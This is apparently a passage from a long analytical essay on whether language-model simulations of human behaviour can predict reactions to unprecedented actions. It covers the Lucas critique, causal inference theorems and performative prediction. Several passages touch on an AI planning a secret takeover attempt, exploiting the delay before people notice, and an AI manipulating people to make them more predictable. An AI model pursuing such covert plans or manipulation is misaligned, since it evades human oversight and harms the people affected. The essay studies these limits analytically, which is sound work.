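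The last row of the table compares the mixture with blind guessing. In a game with ten options, blind guessing gives each a probability of 10%, and the mixture's ratio of 1.22 raises that to only about 12% for the choices people make. Dividing 1.22 by 1.54, the mixture's ratio to GPT-4o without instructions, gives 0.79, so GPT-4o gave people's real choices about a fifth less probability than blind guessing did. By the same calculation, the two theories also did worse than blind guessing, so the mixture's large lead over its rivals was partly due to their poor predictions.

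The mixture still had some success. About 24% of people made the choice to which the mixture gave the highest probability, and 53% made one of its top three. Many of the games were unlike the original, and the mixture did not do significantly worse than any rival under any of the eleven bonus rules.

The 1,500 games were essentially a random sample, so the results hold, within the usual margin of error, for the average across all 883,320. Manning and Horton say the guarantee doesn't extend beyond this family of games, which they had fixed before collecting the data. It also doesn't cover any particular game within the family, so the mixture might do badly on some of them. They write that applying such instructions to a new environment requires "an unavoidable inductive leap".

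### A disruption to ordinary life

Disaster planners would like to simulate events that a city has never experienced. Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026), in *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, tested this idea on Philadelphia's July 2024 heatwave. Heatwaves have plenty of precedents, but the simulation had no data on how people behaved during this one.

Xia, Kuang and Hu compared two simulations with a survey of households taken during a heatwave. In one, language-model agents decided what to do mainly from general needs such as food and rest. In the other, the agents also had demographic profiles and typical daily routines from national surveys. The agents with routines matched the household survey far better, with an average correlation of 0.84 between simulated and reported activities through the day, compared with 0.35 for the agents without them.

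The correlation of 0.84 could overstate accuracy. People sleep at night and work in the daytime whatever the weather, so a simulation that did not respond to the heat at all could still match much of their day. A planner needs to know what the heat changed. The simulation with routines produced a change only 46.4% as large as the real one, and the simulation without them produced one 20.6% as large.

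The 46.4% is uncertain because the data on normal days came from a national time-use survey and the data on the heatwave came from a different survey, so part of the apparent change may come from that difference. The results even show people spending more time on work or study in the heat. Xia and colleagues suggest that the simulation lacked things that shape people's reactions, such as employers' schedules and conditions inside the home.

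Language models exaggerated the effects of a change in the survey experiments described earlier, but understated them here. A planner therefore can't use the same correction for every kind of task, such as always halving the predicted effect.

### Moves that a player never made

An agent choosing between actions has to predict the results of some it will never take. Records of past behaviour cannot show whether those predictions are correct, but a game with fixed rules can. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. The players write their orders in secret, and all the orders then take effect together. A computer program that applies the rules can compute the result of any set of orders.

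The first test was to predict the next board in games between people. An open 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on records of play, predicted the entire board correctly in 65.1% of cases when it knew everyone's orders and in 20.8% when it knew only one player's. In the phases when armies and fleets move and fight, its accuracy was 30.8% with everyone's orders and 1.8% with only one player's.

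Predicting the whole board is a severe test, because a single misplaced army counts as a failure and nobody could guess every secret order of six opponents. But the comparison shows that the model had learned a good deal about the rules and much less about what the other players would do. With 16 times as much training data, a smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 88.4% when it was given all the orders, but only from 20.1% to 25.4% when it was given one player's.

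Ni and colleagues then replaced a player's orders with ones the player had not given. They used random legal orders, changed the order of only one army or fleet, or ordered every unit to stay where it was. The models predicted the board for both the original and the replacement orders, and the researchers compared the predicted difference with the true one.

The table gives two scores. F1 combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that the model predicted, and a perfect score is 100. The false-alarm rate is how often the model predicted a change although the replacement orders led to exactly the same board.

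| Model | F1, one player's orders known | F1, all orders known | False alarms, one player's orders known | False alarms, all orders known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 47.7 | 30.1 | 45.9% | 89.7% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 56.5 | 57.9 | 40.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 44.0 | 73.0 | 51.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 44.3 | 77.3 | 59.6% | 29.4% |

The fine-tuned models were much better at judging the new orders when they were given the other players' orders. Without that information, a model may assume different orders for the opponents each time and wrongly attribute the result to its own move. The GPT-6 models were not fine-tuned on Diplomacy and often gave different answers to the same prompt, which must account for some of their false alarms.

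These scores measure something narrower than the ability to predict reactions, because the program always kept the other players' orders as they had been in the real game. That is correct for a single turn, since opponents cannot see a secret order before they write their own. In a real game, they would see the new move on the board and respond in the next turn, but the test ends before then.

In an experiment closer to the position of a planning agent, Ni and colleagues had an agent consider up to ten sets of orders each turn and choose the one with the best predicted result. The opponents were copies of DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players. When the agent's model had the opponents' orders, considering more candidates improved the agent's results in the game. When it didn't, considering more candidates raised the predicted result but hardly improved the real one, because the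 agent was picking orders that its model overrated. Since the opponents were programs, the experiment doesn't show how large the error would be against people.

### Stakes, groups and new responses

In all these games, the players had little to lose. The people in the test of 1,500 games received 50 cents each, and 1% of them also received a bonus averaging $23. A passenger on the locked bus might be afraid of missing the last train home or of being hurt. The heatwave affected people's real lives, but most of the changes it caused to their days were small. None of the tests shows whether a model that predicts choices over a few dollars could predict what people do when they fear for their safety, their job or their country.

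The tests also give people little chance to act together. In the games Manning and Horton designed, each person makes one choice and is paired with a stranger only afterwards, so players cannot talk, agree on a plan or copy each other. Most of the Diplomacy data come from games where players could not exchange messages. Ni and colleagues also used games with negotiation, but giving the models one player's messages barely improved the predictions.

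Almost every test gives people a fixed list of possible responses. A player chooses a number in a range or gives a legal order, and the researchers score the probability that the model gave to each response. They cannot score a response that isn't on the list. Following their preregistered plan, Manning and Horton even removed participants who chose a number outside the permitted range, which is reasonable in a study of how people play a game. But when a company does something unprecedented, its passengers aren't limited to a list. One might climb out through the roof hatch, and another might film the driver and start a campaign that closes the company down.

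## Does the Lucas critique apply to a model that learned about people from text?

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model can forecast an economy well and still be useless for judging a new policy. He was criticising the large statistical models that governments used at the time, but his argument concerns any prediction based on past behaviour. Economists call it the Lucas critique, and it is the main theoretical reason to doubt that a simulated human that passes tests on familiar behaviour will also predict reactions to an unprecedented action. But the critique holds only under certain conditions, and some economists think language models are less exposed to it.

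### Lucas's argument

The best-known case is inflation and unemployment. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting higher inflation. *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, a blog post by arpitrage and Imas, recounts how this failed in the 1970s. Oil prices pushed up both inflation and unemployment, and expansionary policy did not bring unemployment back down. The old pattern had depended on people not expecting the inflation, but workers who expected it demanded higher wages, and firms hired fewer of them.

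The models that Lucas criticised describe the next state of the economy as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the things a government controls, ε is chance, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, an economist puts new values of x into the formula and calculates y. This works only if F and θ stay the same when the policy changes.

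Lucas objected that F and θ summarise people's decision rules, such as how much they save or what wage they ask for. A sensible decision about saving depends on the prices, taxes and income a person expects, which depend on the policy they expect. When people come to expect a different policy, they change their rules, and F and θ change too. Better statistics would not solve this, because even a perfect estimate of the old θ would be wrong under the new policy.

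Lucas granted that the models forecast well in the short term and would probably get better. But forecasters kept refitting their equations, rarely used data from before 1947, and adjusted each forecast in the light of recent errors. Lucas compared this to tracking parameters that drift at random, which can give an accurate forecast for the next quarter but leave the long-run effects of a policy completely uncertain. He concluded that success in forecasting was no evidence of accuracy about new policies. The same objection applies to validate-then-simulate, which relies on a match with held-out survey answers instead of a good forecast.

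Some relationships do survive a change of policy. In one theory that Lucas discusses, people spend a fraction k of their permanent income, which is roughly the income they expect over the long run. Their actual income also has temporary ups and downs. An economist who sees only actual income and spending will find that, for each extra pound of income, people spend

k × Var(permanent) / (Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)).

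Suppose that k is 0.9 and that the variance of permanent income is four times that of temporary income. People then spend 72p of each extra pound. If the government starts making irregular one-off payments that raise the variance of temporary income to match that of permanent income, people will spend only 45p of each extra pound, although k is still 0.9.

The 72p is a reduced-form relationship, an observed regularity between circumstances and behaviour that leaves out what produces it. The rule that people spend 90% of their permanent income is a structural relationship, one that stays the same under the change being considered. A relationship can therefore be structural for one change and not for another. If the government promised everyone a generous pension, for example, people might save less and k might rise above 90%.

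### An alarm that everyone ignores

An invented example shows how people who never change their way of reasoning can still reverse their behaviour. An office building has an intruder alarm. The night staff believe that the chance of an intruder on any given night is 0.001. They know that the alarm rings with probability 0.9 if there is an intruder and 0.05 if there isn't, and they leave their desks only if they think the chance of an intruder is above 20%. When the alarm rings, Bayes' rule gives that chance as

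(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018.

When the alarm rings, the chance of a real intruder is about 1.8%, so everyone keeps working. If the staff's beliefs are accurate, the alarm will ring about 500 times in 10,000 nights, about nine of them because of a real intruder, and nobody will react to any of the 500. A model trained on these nights will predict that nobody reacts to the alarm, and it will be right every time. Testers could hold back some staff, some nights or a whole floor of the building from training, and the model would still get a perfect score.

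Then the staff hear that a gang is breaking into offices nearby, and they raise their estimate for any given night to 10%. The next time the alarm rings, the calculation gives

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

Everyone leaves their desk. The reduced-form relationship, "nobody reacts", was always right before the news and is always wrong after it. The structural relationship, Bayes' rule and the 20% threshold, has not changed.

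A much smaller change in belief would have been enough. The alarm multiplies the odds of an intruder by 0.9/0.05, or 18, so the staff will react once their estimate for an ordinary night passes about 1.4%. The 10,000 nights don't reveal this tipping point, because the staff's estimate never moved. If the news had raised the estimate only to 1%, the alarm would have raised it to about 15%, and the old pattern would have held, with everyone staying put. The Lucas critique therefore shows that a regularity may fail after a change, and that someone who knows only the regularity cannot tell whether it will.

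### Changes that people do not notice

The Lucas critique applies once people recognise that something has changed. The staff changed their behaviour when they heard about the gang, which may have been some time after it arrived. On the gang's first night in the building, the staff still put the chance of an intruder at 0.001, so they stayed at their desks when the alarm rang. A model that predicted "nobody reacts" would have been right about that night, even though no gang had ever worked in the district before.

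In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) studied how far a central bank can go before the public recognises a change. In their theoretical model, the money supply grows under one of two policy regimes, a low-growth regime that lasts 30 years on average and a high-growth regime that lasts 10. The public sees how fast money grows and uses Bayes' rule to infer which regime is in force. A policy move therefore has a direct effect, which the old relationships predict, and a further effect if people conclude that the regime has changed and alter their decision rules.

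Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its direct effects stay within their normal historical range, which they put at clearly less than two standard deviations. People then have no reason to suspect a new regime, and the old relationships still predict well. They found that many of the moves the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest but can still be large enough to matter.

They also found that a small but persistent intervention is more likely to make a fitted model's predictions fail than a large but brief one. This is plausible because small pieces of evidence add up. Suppose passengers think there is a 1% chance that the bus company has changed how it treats them. One strange event that is ten times as likely under a new regime as under the old one raises this to only 9%. Five smaller events, each just three times as likely under the new regime, raise it to 71% if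 they are independent.

Later economists have applied the test of modesty more widely. Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, used it for announcements about future interest rates. He argued that one should trust the simulated effects only if the announcement is unlikely to change people's beliefs about how the central bank conducts policy. The models he tested already included people's expectations, so including expectations doesn't always remove the need for this check.

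Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, show how easily a planner can leave the modest range. They calculated the best path for the US interest rate over eight quarters from the start of 2006, assuming that each move would surprise the public. That path required large surprises for several quarters in a row. They note that this makes the assumption less credible, since the public would eventually stop being surprised. An AI agent that searched for the plan with the best predicted result could make the same mistake.

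They also consider a policymaker who announces the path in advance, building on results by McKay and Wolf and by Barnichon and Mesters that hold for a large class of linear economic models. If researchers know how people responded to enough distinct policy surprises, including news about future policy, they can work out the response to a rule that nobody has tried, and the Lucas critique does not undermine the answer. Past responses can therefore be enough to predict the response to a new policy, provided that it is equivalent to a combination of surprises people have already experienced.

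The most novel actions are rarely small departures from normal behaviour. A driver locking the doors and charging £2 to get off might be 10,000 times as likely under a new regime as under the old one. If the passengers had thought there was a 1% chance that a new regime had begun, seeing this once would raise it to 99%. An actor can avoid this only by making a new action look like a familiar one, and only until people notice the difference. How much of an AI takeover attempt could be over by then is a separate question.

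Leeper and Zha's framework also assumes that people already know what the alternative regime would look like. They criticise older studies for assuming that the public had thought a change of policy impossible, and instead give every regime some probability from the start. That is reasonable for a central bank, whose past includes both high and low inflation. Passengers on a locked bus may have no alternative in mind. Before they can weigh the evidence, they have to think of explanations, such as a robbery, a prank or a new company rule. The framework can identify when the old pattern stops being reliable, but it cannot predict the new one in a case like this.

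### Can a language model reason its way to the new response?

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argue that language models are less exposed to the critique than the models Lucas criticised, which contained fixed rules of behaviour. A language model, they argue, can reason about the new situation, so its predicted response can change along with the policy. They call a simulated human *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Economists give *Homo economicus* preferences, information and a budget, and deduce what it would do. Horton and colleagues specify the same things in a prompt.

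Language models have an advantage over the models of the 1970s. In the alarm example, a statistical model fitted to the 10,000 nights can only predict that nobody will react. A language model given a description of the building and the news about the gang may well predict that the staff will leave their desks, although nothing like that has happened there.

Horton and colleagues make the argument in a single paragraph and do not test it directly. The argument holds only if a language model reproduces how people reason, not just what they have done and written. In familiar cases, reproducing either one leads to the same prediction, so a test has to use cases where the predictions would differ.

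The economist Ryan Oprea found that people show the same well-known pattern of errors when they value a lottery and when they value a "mirror", a task that resembles the lottery but involves no risk. This suggests that the errors come from the complexity of the task. Horton and colleagues gave both tasks to five language models, with many probabilities that Oprea had not used, and the models' answers to the two tasks generally moved together. The researchers think memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since mirrors were new and decades of research had tied the pattern to risk. The result is some evidence that the models learned something more general about how people handle complicated choices.

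In the same experiment, the three more capable models mostly gave the mathematically correct value, so by default they reasoned better than people do. They showed the human pattern most clearly when the prompt described someone who was "very bad at math". GPT-4o's nearly uniform play in the 11–20 game was a similar failure. A model can reason well about a new situation and still mispredict people, and a more capable model may need more help to reproduce human mistakes.

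Another of their experiments comes closer to a change of policy. Forty-three language models played an employer who had to hire one of two dishwashers, one with a year's experience and one with none. In some versions, a minimum wage of $15 an hour raised any lower wage request to $15. The minimum wage made the simulated employers choose experienced workers more often, and Horton had found an effect in the same direction in a field experiment with real employers.

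This result does little to answer the Lucas critique. The simulated employers saw only the final wage requests and did not know there was a minimum wage. They made the same trade-off between cost and experience at different wages, so they had no reason to revise their beliefs about policy. The prediction resembles the forecast for college tuition, in which a new fee has exactly the same effect as a familiar change in earnings.

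When the experiment's prompt mentioned that dishwashers typically ask for $12 an hour, the estimated effect on the hired worker's wage rose from $1.31 to $1.98 an hour, and the effect on experience rose from about one month to about three. Horton and colleagues suggest that the models supplied their own typical wage when the prompt didn't mention one, and they point out that people may do this too. But when an action is unprecedented, most of the prediction depends on beliefs that the prompt leaves out. If the prompt describes a locked bus without specifying what the passengers think is going on, the model has to fill that in, and it can draw only on cases that somebody has already written about.

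It therefore helps to separate predicting what people will do, given their beliefs, from predicting what they will come to believe. If the prompt includes the night staff's estimate of 10%, the model only has to predict what they will do. Someone planning an unprecedented action also has to predict whether the estimate will rise to 1% or to 10%, how quickly, and whether everyone's will rise together. The reply by Horton and colleagues is convincing about predicting actions from known beliefs, but much less convincing about predicting the beliefs themselves.

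There is also evidence that models sometimes repeat the record, as they did when Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of moral scenarios. Horton and colleagues themselves describe a model that other researchers trained on taxi journeys in New York. It predicted routes between new pairs of junctions very accurately. But the street map implied by its predictions left out real streets and included imaginary ones, and the predictions became far less accurate when the researchers introduced detours. The model had learned how taxis travel while the roads are open, which is a reduced-form relationship.

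Horton and colleagues answer by recommending that simulated people be given general rules from economic theory. They compare these to the rules that let a driver cross a city without a complete map, such as stopping at stop signs and watching the road. Manning and Horton's success with levels of reasoning shows that this approach can work across a large family of games. But it requires knowing which theory applies, and the planner often doesn't know that when an action is unprecedented.

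Asking a language model about the inflation of the 1970s will not show whether the Lucas critique applies to it, because the model may repeat explanations from its training text. Horton and colleagues are cautious about simulations where no human data exist. They recommend using such simulations to explore ideas, and they expect the best results in settings that text covers well.

### Tests on simulated economies

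Economists cannot change a country's policy regime just to test a model, but they can simulate an economy from equations and train a neural network on the resulting data. They can then change the policy in the equations and compare the network's predictions with what happens in the simulation. Both of the following experiments did this with networks trained from scratch on numbers. The networks included transformers, the type on which language models are built, but neither experiment used a language model.

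The experiment by arpitrage and Imas simulated an economy using the New Keynesian model, a standard theory in which output, inflation and the interest rate depend on one another and on what people expect. They tested the transformer on versions of the economy with parameters that were not in its training data. Its predictions stayed close to the true path over 50 periods, although they slightly underestimated the extreme peaks and troughs.

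They then gave the economy a single shock, such as a surprise change of policy. The transformer generally got the initial direction of the effect right and its size roughly right. It was worse at predicting how the effect developed. Its predictions oscillated too much and sometimes changed sign when the true economy did not. A linear regression of the kind Lucas criticised made much larger errors, with a mean squared error about ten times as high in predicting the economy's path.

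The comparison favoured the transformer because it had been given the economy's parameters and shocks, as arpitrage and Imas acknowledged after readers raised the point. A central bank never has such information about a real economy, and a planner has nothing like it about people's reactions to a new action. arpitrage and Imas also ran a test in which the transformer saw only the economic data, and it still beat a standard statistical method. They conclude that transformers weaken the Lucas critique in practice for "nearby" changes of policy but don't abolish it.

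Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, built a larger benchmark from eight simulated economies. Each network had to predict an economy's next state from its current state and the next shocks. The networks were accurate in conditions like those in their training data. In the economy Xu studied most closely, their errors ranged from 0.004 to 0.08, relative to how much the economy normally varies. With shocks five times the normal size, the transformer's error rose to 3.8.

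Xu also changed the policy. The table shows the transformer's errors under the new policy when it had trained only on the old one and when its training data also included extreme shocks and a range of other policies.

| New policy | Does the economy move to conditions it rarely or never reached before? | Error, trained on old policy only | Error, trained on many policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | Yes | 2.91 | 0.30 |
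| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | No | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | Yes | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Higher carbon tax | Yes | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | Yes | 15.11 | 0.30 |

A policy change alone did not cause a large error. When the central bank reacted more strongly to inflation, the economy stayed within a narrower range than before, so the transformer was still predicting conditions like those it had trained on. The other policies created conditions unlike those in its training data, and the errors were far larger. The economy with the small error was also New Keynesian, like the one arpitrage and Imas used, so their encouraging result may partly depend on that choice.

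Xu explains the failures by splitting the economy into parts. The next state is G(x, π(x), ε), where x is the current state, π is the policy rule and ε is chance. A model that has learned G separately can replace the old π with the new one, but a model that has learned only the economy's overall behaviour under the old rule cannot, because it has not separated G from π. Even the first model has a problem when people look ahead, because G then depends on the policy they expect, so the modeller has to work out again what people would decide under the new rule.

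The large improvement in the last column is partly good news for language models, because their training text describes many policies, disasters and changes of regime. But Xu's wider training data covered the same range of policies as the test, so the transformer was not predicting the effects of an unfamiliar policy. The wider data also came from the true equations, which nobody has for real people. Xu warns that artificial data from a wrong theory could make a model confidently wrong. Xu has not yet checked whether varied data from a source without economic theory would have helped as much. Better-tuned networks might also have failed less badly.

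The people in these economies are also modelled by equations, as people who know the policy rule and respond to it optimally. So neither experiment includes people having to work out what a strange event means, which is what makes reactions to an unprecedented action so hard to predict.

### What can a model learn from observation?

The experiments don't show whether a model that had seen enough ordinary behaviour could work out the effects of any action. Horton and colleagues say that no statistical method can guarantee accuracy in new settings without a correct causal model. Two mathematical results make this more precise.

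Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022). They assume that the data come from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of some of the others and of chance. They distinguish what happens in the usual course of things from what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable to a chosen value. For almost every such model, even complete knowledge of the observations leaves the effects of some interventions undetermined, because another causal model fits the observations exactly but gives different effects. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a model drawn at random would have zero probability of being one.

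For example, half of the bus company's buses carry a notice asking passengers to pay. On those buses 90% of passengers pay, compared with 70% on the others. If the notices cause the difference, putting one on every bus will raise payment to 90% everywhere. If the company happened to put the notices on routes where more people pay anyway, putting one on every bus will leave the average at 80%. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, and the company can't find out which is right by collecting more records of the same kind.

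A model could therefore predict ordinary behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when someone acts differently. But the theorem only covers what can be inferred from observations alone. An analyst who also has experimental results, or justified assumptions about what causes what, can often calculate the effect of an intervention. A language model's training text includes reports of experiments and of policies governments tried, and people's explanations of their actions.

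None of those reports covers an unprecedented action, so the prediction depends on causal assumptions that the model learned from other cases. Those assumptions may be right, but the theorem implies that accuracy on ordinary behaviour generally can't show that they are.

Richens and Everitt, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), proved a result that is more favourable to AI. They consider an agent that has to make good decisions after changes to the processes that determine the variables in its environment, and that is told which change has occurred. If its results stay close to the best possible across a large enough set of changes, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that matter to its goal, and one could reconstruct that model from its choices. The closer the results are to the best possible, the more accurate the model is.

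The proof requires that the best decision differs between some of the shifts, since otherwise the agent could succeed by always doing the same thing. It also requires that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine how good the decision is. A weather forecaster meets this condition because the forecast has no effect on the rain. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, the result holds for almost every environment, but not all.

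This supports part of Horton and colleagues' case. An AI that coped well with a wide range of changed social situations would have to know more than a list of past reactions. But the conclusion follows only for an agent that adapts well to many such changes. High scores on familiar surveys don't show that an AI can do this, and results on new tasks have been too mixed to show it. The proof also doesn't cover an agent whose own action changes how people behave, and an AI planning an unprecedented action is such an agent.

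In the night staff example, the record that would count is one of correct predictions before and after many changes in the staff's beliefs, some small and some large. A model with that record would have had to learn that the staff start to react at an estimate of about 1.4%, whereas a model could predict 10,000 ordinary nights perfectly without learning that they would ever react.

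## Can a prediction stay true when people react to it or to the predictor?

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. If a newspaper predicts a petrol shortage, drivers may rush to fill their tanks and cause one. Reflexivity means that a prediction, or action based on it, changes the behaviour being predicted. It adds to the difficulty that the Lucas critique describes, because even a forecaster who knew exactly how people respond to events would have to allow for the effect of the forecast.

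Discussions of reflexivity often conflate three situations. A forecaster may publish a prediction, and people react to it. Someone may keep a prediction secret and use it to choose an action, so that people see only the action. Or people may try to work out what the forecaster expects so they can do something different.

### A published forecast

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Herbert Simon (1954) replied that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions to a forecast in advance. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt mainly with market prices, and Simon's paper dealt with election polls.

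Suppose that the bus company is about to launch a season ticket, and that 50% of its regular passengers would buy one if nobody made any forecast. Passengers are keener on the ticket when they expect others to buy it. If the company announces that a share p will buy, the share who actually do so is

R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

If the company announces the 50% it privately expects, 55% buy and the announcement is wrong. If it announces 80%, only 70% buy. But if it announces 60%, the share who buy is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6, which is 60%. Mathematicians call a value where R(p) = p a fixed point.

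A fixed point must exist if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the result jump. Because a share must lie between 0 and 1, R(p) − p is zero or more when the company announces 0, and zero or less when it announces 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal zero for some announcement from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends this argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

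The forecaster cannot work out what to announce from the proof alone. As Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement. Suppose half the passengers ignore the company and behave as if it had announced nothing. R is then 0.4 + 0.25p, and the correct announcement is about 53%. If the company still announced 60%, it would sell to only 55%. The strength of the reaction also varies with the subject. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies*, found that published polls change people's own attitudes to policies, and that the size of the change depends on the issue.

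Without continuity, there may be no correct announcement at all, an objection the philosopher Michael Scriven raised to Simon's argument. For example, a candidate might be set to win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. But 4% of voters want to show her some support without her winning, so they switch to her opponent whenever a forecast puts her above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a result of 48%, and any other forecast leads to 52%. If only 1% would switch, a forecast of 51% would come true. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) considers such jumps in the result plausible, because 50% is the point at which a forecast starts to favour the other candidate.

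In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that under uncertainty, even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can get round the jump by randomising, as Perdomo (2025) showed in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In the election example, the pollster could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 50% or a fraction more. The result is 52% after the first announcement and 48% after the second, so over many such elections the average forecast matches the average result. But each forecast is still wrong by two points, so someone who acts only once will receive a forecast with that error.

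Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be correct on average and still nearly useless. In his example, an event's probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Randomising between 50% and slightly more gives forecasts that match the event's frequency almost perfectly, but they are no better than a coin toss at predicting whether it will happen. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecaster would be most accurate by using the forecast to steer people, since a forecast of 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, for an error of 0.01.

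### Refitting until the predictions settle

Machine-learning researchers call this problem performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that a borrower is likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Firms usually deal with such changes by repeatedly refitting the model to the latest data.

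In the season ticket example, refitting works. If the company announces 50% in the first month and then announces the previous month's result each month, its forecasts are 50%, 55%, 57.5%, 58.75% and so on. The distance from 60% halves each time.

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this happens in general. Let ε measure how strongly people's behaviour responds to a change in the model, and let β and γ describe the shape of the error measure (its smoothness and its minimum curvature). Refitting settles on a single model if

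εβ/γ < 1.

For squared error in the season ticket example, β/γ is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. If people respond too strongly, or if their response jumps, refitting may never settle. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) describe a case where the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or less, and 0 whenever it predicts more. The refitted model's prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 for ever.

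Such jumps also occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools that a student's likelihood of graduating changes abruptly at a cutoff in the predicted probability. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny difference in the prediction can determine whether a student gets help.

Farina and Perdomo's main result is that randomising solves this problem too. Many common learning methods produce a series of models, and a forecaster can choose among them at random. After enough rounds, no single alternative model would predict the resulting data noticeably better on average. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond to each model.

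A settled model can still be a bad one. Suppose a bank predicts that 5% of a group will default, charges them little interest, and 5% default. If it had predicted 30% instead, it would have charged so much interest that 30% defaulted. Refitting the model would change neither prediction, but borrowers are far worse off with the second. Perdomo and colleagues prove that all settled models are close to the one with the smallest error if the error measure is well behaved and people respond only weakly. The danger of settling on a bad model is therefore greatest when people respond strongly.

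When a forecast affects the outcome, an inaccurate forecast can have a smaller average error than an accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the probability of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% matches the coin's actual probability. But a forecast of about 83% has a slightly smaller average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. If developers rewarded an AI system only for small errors, it could similarly gain by making people more predictable.

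Perdomo and colleagues assume that people always respond to the same model in the same way, however often they have met it. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to people whose response depends on every earlier model. All of this requires many rounds, but someone planning an unprecedented action has no earlier rounds to learn from and may get only one.

### A secret forecast

A forecaster who keeps a prediction secret does not need a fixed point. The bus company can predict how passengers will respond to an action without the prediction affecting them. In a passage that Palacio-Vera quotes, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions". They had shown that a published forecast can still be accurate, but a forecaster must still know how people respond to events, and nobody has measured how they respond to an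 unprecedented action.

Secrecy can also make prediction harder. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Savers in a bank run are trackers, and drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits. If nearly everyone is a tracker, the outcome depends on what people happen to expect, so a correct private prediction may be impossible. A public forecast that everyone believes could still come true, because it would give them all the same expectation. If passengers on the locked bus will refuse to pay only when they expect the others to refuse, a company that keeps its forecast secret cannot use it to coordinate them.

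People also react to the action itself. If the police predict where burglaries will happen and send patrols there, burglars may stay away even though they haven't seen the forecast. The action can also reveal the forecast. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent refuses to cover a motorist against collisions after looking at his record. The motorist infers that the agent expects him to have another accident, so he drives more carefully and proves the agent wrong. Likewise, a company that locks the doors and asks for £2 shows that it expects people to pay, and some passengers may refuse for that reason.

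People who suspect that an action is coming can change their behaviour before anyone acts. Suppose the company has secretly and correctly predicted that 80% of unsuspecting passengers would pay to get off a locked bus. Then a rumour of the plan spreads. Some passengers start carrying a small hammer for the windows, others agree that nobody will pay, and a few complain to the council. The company has neither published its forecast nor locked a door, but the forecast no longer applies because it assumed that passengers suspected nothing. To correct it, the company would need to know what each passenger has heard, and asking them would spread the rumour further. An AI that planned in secret would face the same problem if people already suspected such a plan.

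Secrecy is most useful when the action is over before people can respond. People may then behave as they did before until it is too late, as on the gang's first night in the office building. The actor can rely on this less as the action takes longer and involves more people.

### Outguessing the forecaster

Morgenstern illustrated the third situation with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he hopes to catch a boat to the Continent. His enemy Moriarty has seen him leave and can follow in a faster train. Holmes's train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. Moriarty will expect Holmes to go to Dover, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty may expect that too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. The steps resemble the levels of reasoning in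 the 11–20 game.

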